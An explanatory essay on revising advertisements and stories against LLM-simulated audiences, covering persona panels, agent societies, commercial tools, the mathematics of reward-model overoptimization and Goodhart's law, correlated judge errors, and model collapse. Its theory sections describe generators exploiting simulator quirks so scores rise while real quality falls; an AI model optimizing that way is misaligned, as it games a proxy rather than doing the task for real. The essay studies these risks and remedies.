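# Optimizing stories, music and advertisements against simulated audiences, and what it may do to culture

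## How a simulated audience is used to revise a work

A *simulated audience* is a set of language-model agents that react to a story, song or advertisement in place of people. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible text. A user instructs it to answer as a particular person, such as a 34-year-old nurse who rents a flat in Ohio and dislikes cooking. This description is the *persona*, and it may include age, interests, biography or past behaviour. A model answering under a persona is one agent. Marketing firms sell panels of these agents as "synthetic audiences", "synthetic research" or "digital twins".

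Advertisers have long tested work on people through focus groups, surveys and A/B tests, in which random groups of the public see different versions. Each test takes days or weeks and costs money, which limits how often anyone can revise. A simulated audience removes most of that limit. A writer or a program can generate versions, score them on the simulated audience, keep or rewrite the best, and repeat this *revision loop* dozens of times. What the loop selects for is an open question. The winning version may be one that people like, but it may also have won because of an error in the simulation or the taste of the one model that plays everybody in the audience.

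### One burger advertisement, ten rounds

In *TextBO*, Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) ran the loop without human involvement. One of their eight invented products was GreenBite, a plant-based burger patty. From a written brief, they generated 64 detailed prompts for Google's image generator Imagen 4, which turned each prompt into an advertisement. They started with the five ads the simulated audience rated worst, so that later gains would come from the procedure rather than a lucky start. Each of the five went through ten rounds, and each round worked as follows.

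1. A "critic" model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the current prompt and some notes on what has worked so far, and proposes five edits. One might be to show the burger at a barbecue with friends instead of alone on a plate.
2. Each edit produces a new prompt, and each prompt a new ad.
3. The critic compares the five ads in pairs and keeps the one it predicts will do best. Steps 1 to 3 run five times.
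4. The surviving ad goes to 200 personas, which the system draws at random. For each one the model rates the ad's effectiveness from 1 to 5.
5. If the average rating has not risen, the system goes back to the previous version.
6. The critic compares the best and worst ads to date and rewrites the notes, which might now recommend warm lighting or warn against cluttered backgrounds.

The personas came from 2,058 Americans who had each answered a survey of about 500 questions. To rate an ad as one of them, the model takes in that person's answers and then assigns a probability to each possible rating. The ad's score is the average expected rating:

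s = (1/L) Σᵢ Σₖ k · pᵢ(k)

Here L is the number of personas (200), k is a rating from 1 to 5, and pᵢ(k) is the probability that persona i gives rating k. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) calculates how many personas are needed to distinguish two ads by such a score, and describes 200 as acceptable and 500 as more cautious.

A full run for one product involves 1,250 candidate images and 10,000 persona ratings. The average score across the eight products rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale when rated by 411 personas not used in the revision. GEPA, an existing method that tries one edit at a time, gained 0.32 points from the same start. By the third round, both methods had scored higher than the best of the original 64 ads. Choosing that ad would have been *best-of-n selection*, which means generating n versions and keeping the one with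 the highest score.

Kang and Yoganarasimhan did not show the ads to people. They wanted a test bed for comparing algorithms, and they grant that the simulated preferences may not match real ones. Gemini proposed the edits, picked the winners and simulated all the consumers. In a separate run, the researchers had Gemini rate the ads without personas, as a plain *language-model judge* (a model that rates or compares works, with or without a persona). They used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the critic to keep the judge's preferences from influencing the edits. The scores rose in much the same way and were somewhat higher overall, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.39 reflects the tastes of those 411 Americans and how much reflects Gemini's own preferences.

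The *simulated score* is the approval, choice share or spread that a work gets from the simulated audience. The *human response* is what real people choose, click, buy, finish or say they like. A *simulator quirk* is a feature that raises the simulated score but leaves the human response unchanged or lowers it. If visible grill marks have this effect when Gemini is the simulated audience, ten rounds of revision will tend to add more of them. Revision may eventually reach *overoptimization*, the stage at which the simulated score keeps rising but the human response does not.

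### What goes into an agent

The simplest agent is built from a line of demographics. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured what richer material adds. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, discussing their life stories and views on society, and the same people filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model different portions of this material and had it predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll.

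| What the model received | Share of answers it predicted |
|---|---|
| A short self-written persona | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Guessing the most common answer every time would have scored 59.3%, so demographics alone gave the model almost no information about the individual. When asked again two weeks later, the participants themselves repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Interviews and surveys did not help the model predict choices in economic games played for real money. The questions were also about opinions and habits, which are very different from reactions to a particular advert or short story.

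Simulated audiences can also be based on behavioural records. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (2026) builds simulated viewers for AI-generated video from people's YouTube histories. One model turns 30 of a user's comments into a persona, another criticizes and improves it, and the resulting agent comments on single frames and whole clips. Besides prompting a model, developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its parameters change. A model fine-tuned on records of what real audiences did is a *grounded audience model*.

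Adding detail to a persona does not always improve predictions. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) compared simulated with actual responses to a Google Ads campaign across five demographic segments. The smallest errors came from a plain demographic label plus a remark, in words rather than numbers, that people tend to ignore banner ads. Richer persona descriptions could make the predictions worse. The comparison covered only one campaign, but a life story could plausibly help predict someone's answer to a question about religion and only add noise to a prediction of who clicks on a banner.

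### Panels, societies and two kinds of success

The 200 burger-raters formed a panel, meaning that each agent answered without seeing the others' opinions. In an agent society, the agents exchange messages and can pass a work on to one another.

The best-known simulated society is Smallville, a game world with 25 characters that Park, Morris and colleagues built on ChatGPT in *Generative Agents* (2023). The program keeps a record of each character's experiences in plain language. When a character has to act, the program retrieves the most relevant, recent and important entries. It also periodically condenses entries into more general conclusions ("reflections"), and uses both the entries and the reflections to plan the character's day. The researchers gave one character the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the characters told one another about it until the invitation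 had reached 13 of the 25, and five attended.

How far the invitation spread depended heavily on who knew whom. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-created the episode with another model and varied the number of acquaintances. When each character had four, the invitation reached about 7 of the 25 characters, and when each had ten, it reached about 19. It reached all 25 when every informed character could talk to everyone.

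*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) examined this more carefully with 1,000 agents and four political posts. The prompt told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post and asked for a yes or no on sharing it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, it shared 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Wording mattered most where the social signal was weak. With one sharer among three contacts, agents passed on a gun-rights post 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23%. Because of that gap, the gun-rights post could start with 1.6% of the agents on a sparse network and reach about 73%, while the reach of the others grew only gradually as more agents started them off. The agents had no personas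 and were told to maximize engagement, so the results don't measure how people share, but they do show that a post's reach depends partly on the network.

A revision loop can therefore aim to raise either *approval*, which is the average rating or choice share in a panel, or *spread*, which is the fraction of a society that has passed the work on by the time sharing stops. A panel cannot measure spread because its members have no contacts. A work can also have high approval but little spread, since an advert may please everyone and still give no one a reason to forward it. Simulators built for spread are becoming more common, and *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes a shift in the field from isolated decisions to agents on explicit social graphs. Optimizing for spread is closer than optimizing for approval to *engagement optimization*, the practice of choosing or making content to raise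 measured behaviour such as clicks, likes or watch time.

### Four degrees of pressure

Procedures also differ in how hard they push a work towards a high simulated score.

Choosing among finished versions is the weakest way to optimize a work against a simulated audience. Adobe Research has shown a prototype, Project Face Off, in which a designer supplies several website designs and AI personas stand in for the visitors of an A/B test. Because people or other tools made the designs beforehand, a feature that the simulator overrates can win only if one of the designs already happened to include it.

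When a writer revises a work using a simulated audience's comments, the comments can suggest what to change next. In *RevTogether* (2025), a tool for science stories, the writer highlights a passage and asks for a comment from a "mad scientist" or a "curious girl", both played by a language model, and can ignore the reply. The burger experiment had no person who could reject the comments, and its critic could gradually introduce a quirk through edits that each looked harmless.

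Fine-tuning a generator on the versions a simulated audience prefers teaches it that audience's preferences. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) has simulated readers choose between explanations of a fact-check and trains a rewriting model on their choices. The model then applies those preferences to texts that no simulated reader has rated.

Of the ways to use a simulated audience, reinforcement learning applies the strongest optimization. The generator produces a work, receives the simulated audience's score as its reward, adjusts its parameters, and repeats the process thousands of times. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes this kind of feedback in advertising. A simulated user asks a chatbot a question, receives an answer containing ads, and clicks or ignores each ad, and the ad system optimizes against those clicks. The paper calls its environment "a controlled sandbox, not a substitute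 for real user feedback".

### Commercial use in 2025 and 2026

The commercial tools whose workings are public are mostly at the gentler end of the range. Adobe (2026) announced one, Simulate, on 17 June and promised "highly accurate" synthetic audiences, but gave no figures. According to Adobe's help page, *Create simulated brand analysis*, the marketer uploads up to five versions, picks audience segments and a number of participants, and chooses measures such as message clarity or willingness to try. The software generates the participants, interviews them, scores the versions, recommends a winner and provides transcripts. The page advises using the findings to refine the message or decide what to test live, so the marketer still does the rewriting. Adobe's pitch to customers, *Simulate what your audience will respond to before your campaign goes live* (De Lavalle, 2026), recommends the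 tool at every stage from early concept to finished asset, so one campaign may go through it several times.

The Times of London has used a simulated readership since 2025. According to Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups*, the start-up Electric Twin made a copy of a reader panel from the paper's 642,000 subscribers. The paper used it to test about four names for a business podcast, and "The Business" won. According to Digiday's *News UK turns The Times' first-party data into synthetic audiences for advertisers*, the paper later asked the simulated readers how to frame, name and brand a parenting section. In April 2026 the publisher opened the system to advertisers, who can run surveys, message tests and focus groups on it, according to Advanced Television's *News UK launches Times ExplorAItion tool* (2026).

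Agencies and brands have also adopted simulated audiences. Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* of October 2026 lists Dentsu, WPP and Goodway Group among the agencies, and Magnum, Vans and the skincare maker Kenvue among the brands. A Kenvue manager said a strategy brief that used to take 30 days now takes three. The beauty brand Sacheu tests ideas on personas that its supplier derives from thousands of TikTok and Instagram videos. The coffee company Lavazza came closest to a full cycle of simulated feedback and revision, followed by a check with real people. Its supplier told AdExchanger, in *AI Needs To Cite Its Sources*, that Lavazza changed a package from black to dark blue after feedback from a persona built partly on some 5,000 consumer interviews, then compared the new designs by showing them to real users on Meta's platforms.

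Accuracy figures for simulated audiences come from firms that sell or use them. The Times reports about 92% accuracy for its simulated panel, which it tested on a tenth of its audience data that it had held back. In Digiday's *WTF are synthetic audiences?*, Cynthia Vega of the research company Kantar cites 94% for one use, and Electric Twin's chief executive says its answers matched human ones across seven surveys at perhaps a thousandth of the cost. Vega also ruled out using synthetic audiences to question how content or advertising performs, which is close to what Adobe sells Simulate for.

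Practitioners' most common worry is that simulated audiences drift toward the average. "LLMs give you the top of the bell curve, the most common answer", said Chad Reynolds of Vurvey Labs, whose company sells personas based on video interviews and so has an interest in making this criticism. Digiday's *Data specialist Ideally wants research to be used at the start* calls this regression to the mean probably the biggest risk of synthetic data, and quotes a researcher at another firm who fears "simply recreating the past". In the interview study, Park and colleagues found that agents built from demographics gave much less varied answers than the people they represented, and that adding interviews and surveys closed 57% of the gap. A simulated audience that lacks less common tastes will undervalue a work that a minority would love.

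Buyers seem to recognize some of the limits of simulated audiences. In Digiday's *Why agencies are taking a hybrid approach to synthetic audience research*, Andrea Berki-Nnuji of the agency Crowley Webb says that synthetic data takes a project 80% of the way and that she would struggle to sell research with no humans in it. The consultant Khalil Cassimally is stricter in *Synthetic audiences*, where he says they should be used to narrow the options but never to make the decision.

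### The cultural loop

Once people publish the winners, a slower cycle, the *cultural loop*, can begin. The works enter the text and images on which companies train later models, those models write new works and simulate new audiences, and people who grow up with the results may come to like that sort of thing. A commercial director at The Times's publisher warned of something similar when he said that, without humans at the root, "we'd be modeling on models on models". One fear is *model collapse*, the loss of rare content and variety when developers train models repeatedly on model output. The other is *convergence*, in which works become more alike across authors, models or rounds by some stated measure. No known study follows a work through the whole loop, but researchers have studied several links directly. They have raised simulated scores by revision, compared simulated audiences with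 real ones, tested what language-model judges reward, and retrained models on their own output. They have also watched platforms reward engagement and creators adapt, though with real audiences. Other links rest on inference: that winners of simulated tests will reach later training data in large enough quantities to matter, that living among them will change what people enjoy, and that the next simulated audience will then approve of still more of the same.

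## What theory predicts when an imperfect audience model chooses the winner

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It should apply to a revision loop, which turns the simulated score into a target. But the law doesn't specify how fast the measure deteriorates, or whether the winning work is merely overrated or actually worse than one picked at random. A simple model of the score gives answers to both questions, at least for an idealized loop.

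### Why the winner is partly lucky

Suppose a generator produces versions of the plant-burger advertisement. Each version has a true average liking among people, V, and the simulated audience gives it the score

S = V + X

where X is the simulator's error, positive when it overrates the ad. Assume that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ad with V = 0 is then average for this generator, and one with V = 2 beats about 98% of its output.

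The loop generates n versions and keeps the one with the highest S. An ad can win by being well liked, by being overrated, or by some of both. Because liking and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a high score. If the winner scores 4, its expected liking is 2 and the other 2 points are luck. When the two vary unequally, the rule is

expected liking, given a score of s = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

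where Var is the variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. They call the effect "regressional" Goodhart, since it is the same regression to the mean that makes the top scorer in one exam do a little worse in the next.

The winner is overrated, but its expected liking still rises with the number of versions, from 1.09 with 10 versions to 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. A noisier simulator slows this improvement but doesn't reverse it. If the error has four times the variance of liking, only a fifth of a high score reflects liking, yet the winner from 1,000 versions still has an expected liking of 1.45. With errors of this kind, generating too many versions only wastes computing time.

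### Two ways for liking to fall

Liking can fall back if the simulator's error, X, is *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but height is not. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably tall, whereas if they own $200 million between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. When the simulator's errors are distributed like wealth, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error, and people could like the ad a lot or hardly at all.

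Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the audience model's errors are independent of liking and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the winner's expected liking returns to the generator's average as the score needed to win rises. If the errors' tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and liking has no upper limit, the winner's expected liking grows without bound. Even with heavy-tailed errors, the winner's expected liking can't fall below the generator's average, because a better-liked ad has a better chance of winning when errors are independent of liking.

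It is unclear how often audience models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and found that their scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. An average rating on a scale from 1 to 5 has a ceiling, which rules out a heavy tail in the strict sense. Measuring how far a post spreads may be riskier, since one cascade can reach most of a network while most posts reach hardly anyone. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast top scores can grow. For a family of distributions with tail parameter θ, the highest of n scores grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 versions to 1,000 triples log n, which raises the top score by a factor of about 1.7 in the normal case (θ = 2) and about 9 in a heavier-tailed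 case (θ = 1/2). These factors apply only to the score and don't measure whether people like the winner.

The winner ends up worse than average only if the error is tied to something people dislike, as with a simulator quirk. Suppose 1 version in 200 has heavy grill marks, which add 4 to the simulated score and subtract 2 from human liking. Everything else stays as before.

| Versions generated (n) | Winner's expected score | Chance that the winner has the quirk | Winner's expected liking | Expected liking if there were no quirk |
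|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.27 | 4% | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 3.08 | 11% | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 3.94 | 26% | 0.91 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.67 | 79% | −0.34 | 2.29 |

The feature usually doesn't appear among 10 versions, but among 1,000 about five ads have it, and one of them usually wins. This one rare feature is enough to cause overoptimization. The simulated score keeps rising as versions are added, but expected liking peaks near 30 versions and is below the generator's average by 1,000.

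In this example, expected liking falls to a low of around −0.5 at a few thousand versions, then slowly recovers. After that low, nearly every contender has grill marks, so selection again favours the better-liked ads among them, but it takes roughly 50,000 versions for expected liking to return to zero.

A revision loop is more at risk than this calculation suggests. Among the 1,250 images of one burger run, a 1-in-200 feature would appear about six times, and later rounds build on the ads that survive. If the critic can make the marks heavier each round, raising the score but lowering liking, the recovery at very large n disappears. And if a developer trains the next generator on the winners, the feature starts out more common than 1 in 200.

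### Measured curves

The numbers in the grill-mark example were chosen to produce a peak, but Gao and colleagues found similar peaks in trained models. They needed to know the true quality of very large numbers of outputs, and asking people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this "gold" model marked the one it scored higher. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those labels. The researchers then optimized a text generator against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score corresponds to the simulated audience's score, and the gold model's score corresponds to the human response, which costs almost nothing to measure in this set-up.

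To express how far optimization had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original generator produces output y, π(y) is the probability after optimization, and the sum runs over all outputs. Best-of-n selection has KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed these curves:

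best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the original generator and measured in standard deviations. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each method, and the values depend on the proxy's size and how much data it learned from. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), although its formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

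For best-of-n, d grows slowly, from 1.18 at n = 10 to 2.43 at n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger d for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using d to compare the two methods. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The smooth curves appear only when scores are averaged over many questions, so anyone revising a single advertisement should expect less regular results.

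Luck alone can't explain a falling gold score, as the normal model showed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization produces outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies had a lower β. A generator with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion and exploited the proxy no more.

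These experiments used GPT-3 models from 2022, but later work found much the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

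*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the newest test of how the amount of preference data changes the safe amount of optimization. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This fitted the results far better than growth with M or √M, and slightly better than log M in most tests. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted as well or slightly better.

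Their theory treats the task much like the burger example, as a choice among independent normal draws with limited information about which is best. The gain over the original generator can be at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the term with M in it, further optimization can't bring any guaranteed gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to support it. More data helps slowly. Five hundred times as many comparisons, the range in the experiment, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

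A developer can count M for a grounded audience model, which is fine-tuned on records of real audiences. A panel of prompted personas may have no comparisons for the kind of work in question, so its user can't rely on the formula to decide when to stop. In all three studies, the true scores also came from another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a further gap, between what is rewarded in the labels and what people actually want. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

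### What 200 personas can average away

Simulated audiences have an apparent defence that a single reward model lacks, which is the number of agents. If each persona makes its own mistakes, the mistakes should mostly cancel in the average. How well this works depends on how far the mistakes are shared. Suppose each persona's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two personas have correlation ρ. The average error of L personas then has variance

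σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

As L grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays put. With 200 personas and ρ = 0, averaging cuts the variance to 0.5% of its original size. With ρ = 0.5 it only cuts it to about 50%, and another thousand personas would make almost no difference. The same formula gives the number of independent personas that the panel is worth:

L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

This is 4.9 for 200 personas when ρ = 0.2 and 2.0 when ρ = 0.5. It can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel is.

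ρ is probably high when one base model plays every persona, because only the instructions differ. If Gemini overrates grill marks, it may well do so both as the nurse in Ohio and as a retired teacher in Maine. Averaging can still remove a mistake peculiar to one persona, or dilute one that affects only a small group.

No known study has estimated ρ for personas reacting to advertisements or stories, but the evidence from panels of language-model judges is discouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges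 with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers. Although the three judges came from competing companies, together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Changing the prompt did little to make judges more independent, since on the main dataset those that shared a prompting style were no more correlated than those with different styles. Two copies of a model whose training differed only in the random seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

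These tasks had agreed answers, and a detailed persona changes a prompt more than a different rating format does, so errors about taste may be shared to a different degree. Still, a panel of 200 personas could easily be no more informative than a handful of independent readers.

Suppose the random error X is independent across personas and the panel is large enough for averaging to remove it completely, but all the personas share the quirk about grill marks. The winner's expected liking is then 1.37 for n = 10 versions, 0.96 for n = 100 and −0.76 for n = 1,000. Averaging helps when there are few versions, because random error was the main problem there, but at 1,000 versions the result is worse than the noisy simulator's −0.34. The noise had sometimes let an ordinary ad beat the ones with grill marks, which almost always win once the noise is gone.

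### Remedies, tried on the same example

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Stopping at 30 versions gives an expected liking of 1.11, far better than −0.34, though less than half of what a simulator without the quirk would achieve with 1,000. But the simulated score keeps rising smoothly after actual liking peaks, so it can't be used to find the peak, whose position depends on how common the quirk is. If 1 version in 20 had grill marks, liking would peak at about four versions and reach only about 0.3. So a rule like "never more than 30" is a guess until someone has measured how people respond. Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Gao and colleagues found that this amounted to early stopping, since the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

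The same researchers calculate the effect of collecting fresh human judgments during optimization and retraining the proxy on them. Splitting a reinforcement learning run into k stages, each with a new proxy, adds βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances from each stage sum to d. Retraining reduces the damage from faults that optimization uncovers, but not the effect of ordinary luck on the proxy's scores.

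Using several base models can work much better if they don't share the same quirk. Suppose the loop averages the scores of two models, and only the first overrates grill marks. The second subtracts 2 points for them, which matches how much people dislike them, so the marks add (4 − 2)/2 = 1 point to the average score instead of 4. Even if the random error stays as large as before, the top-scoring of 1,000 versions now has an expected liking of about 2.2, close to the 2.29 of a simulator with no quirk. If both models have the quirk, expected liking is −0.34 again.

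Such combinations, called *ensembles*, are a common recommendation against overoptimization, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists them as one practical direction. The correlations between judges suggest that the choice of models matters a great deal. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading commercial models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves reached 93.3%. In Kohli's experiment, the best single judge did about as well as the panel of nine, or better. The drawback of adding the models least likely to share a quirk is that they may be worse judges.

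A second audience, used only for the final choice, can correct some of the first one's errors. Suppose the first audience picks its ten favourites from 1,000 versions. About three of the ten will have grill marks. A second audience then chooses among the ten. Its random errors are as large as the first audience's but independent of them, and it penalizes grill marks as much as people do. Its choice has an expected liking of about 2.5, which is higher than the 2.29 the first audience would achieve without the quirk, because the second audience also helps screen out ads that ranked high through random error. If the second audience shares the quirk, it will usually pick one of the three ads with grill marks, and expected liking stays below zero.

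The 411 held-out personas in the burger experiment could show whether the ads had been fitted too closely to the personas used in the loop, but they could not expose a quirk of Gemini's, because Gemini played both sets. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) separated training from testing more fully. They trained chatbots on scores from two open models and used three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as judges in one of the final tests. Some chatbots did well only with the simulator they were trained on, so the researchers also propose testing chatbots on simulated users they never met in training, as a cheap substitute for testing with people.

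Only the public can't share a simulator's quirks, because a feature that people also like is not a quirk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly recommends including held-out human judgments in the final evaluation, however high the reward model's score. In the example, people would only have to compare ten ads instead of 1,000. The check loses its value if the maker keeps revising until an ad passes, because the revisions then also select for the second audience's errors.

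## What theory predicts when selected works train the next models

In the cultural loop, later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones, often from versions selected by a simulated audience, an editor or the maker. Two mechanisms could then reduce the variety of the next model's output.

Training on selected works can change later models in two ways. The first is model collapse. A model learns from a finite sample and fits it imperfectly, so rare kinds of work can disappear by accident, even if everybody would like them. The second is selection by a judge, which can remove work the judge scores low and make rare features common. If stories with hopeful endings are more likely to be published than stories with bleak ones, even a model that fits the published stories perfectly will write more hopeful endings than its predecessor did.

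### Losing rare work by accident

Suppose one story in 1,000 consists entirely of letters, and a model learns from 1,000 stories drawn at random. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no such story (0.999^1000). If models only reproduce what is in their samples, neither this model nor any later one trained on its output will then write a story in letters. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that repeating this step with a fixed sample size eventually leaves a single outcome. They call the loss of rare outcomes "early" collapse. In "late" collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They say that, besides sampling error, collapse can also result from a model's inability to represent the data (a single bell curve can't match two separate clusters) or from errors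 introduced by the training procedure.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each stretch of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the articles and had it write the next 64. Each model's continuations became the training data for the next model. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled paragraph about church architecture. The ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

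The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. When they kept none of the original text, later models predicted real articles less well, though they still learned part of the task. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, predictions worsened only slightly. Later models wrote more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also some that it would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for probable continuations instead of sampling at random, and this may explain some of the shift toward probable text.

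### Keeping the old data

In the run without original text, each model was trained only on the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that existing web data remains available when new models appear. They compared *replacing* the data at each round to *accumulating* it, which means keeping the original data and adding each model's output.

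They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With replacement, the models predicted held-out stories worse at each round, but with accumulation they did as well as the first model or better. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still got worse, though more slowly. Models that generate the shapes of molecules behaved similarly. For models that generate faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the text experiment tests whether successive models stay close to starting data that was already machine-written.

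A simpler case shows why accumulation helps. The researchers fitted a straight-line relationship to noisy data, used the fitted line to generate new noisy data, and repeated this n times. If E is the first model's average error, the later errors are

replacing: E · n

accumulating: E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E · π²/6

If each round's data replaces the previous data, the error after ten rounds is 10 times the original. If the data accumulates instead, the error is 1.55 times the original after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65 times, however many rounds follow. Round i contributes only 1/i of the accumulated data, and because the error is squared, that round adds only 1/i² of the original error.

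### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising. Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment can also be read both ways, since Schaeffer and colleagues report that in an earlier version perplexity settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

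According to *Context Collapse* (2026), work on "strong model collapse" found that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Collapse here means that adding more data stops helping, which is different from each generation being worse than the last.

Schaeffer, who also co-wrote the accumulation study, and his colleagues conclude that models trained on accumulating data won't become useless. They do expect rare content to be lost, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. In the simplest sampling model, the number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. With web-sized datasets, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, but a rare form such as the story in letters can vanish long before then.

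Newer theory has concentrated on how much fresh human work is enough. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a bell curve that a program refits at each round to all the data so far, without knowing which items are real. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

Σ (share of real data in the new batch) × (share of the new batch in all data so far) = ∞

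Any fixed share of real data satisfies this, even 1%. If batches are of equal size, the real share can fall towards zero like 1/log t, where t is the round number, but not as fast as 1/√t. But convergence can be very slow. Once machine output makes up more than half of each batch, the estimate of the average converges more slowly than it would with real data alone, and the speed approaches zero as the machine share approaches 100%.

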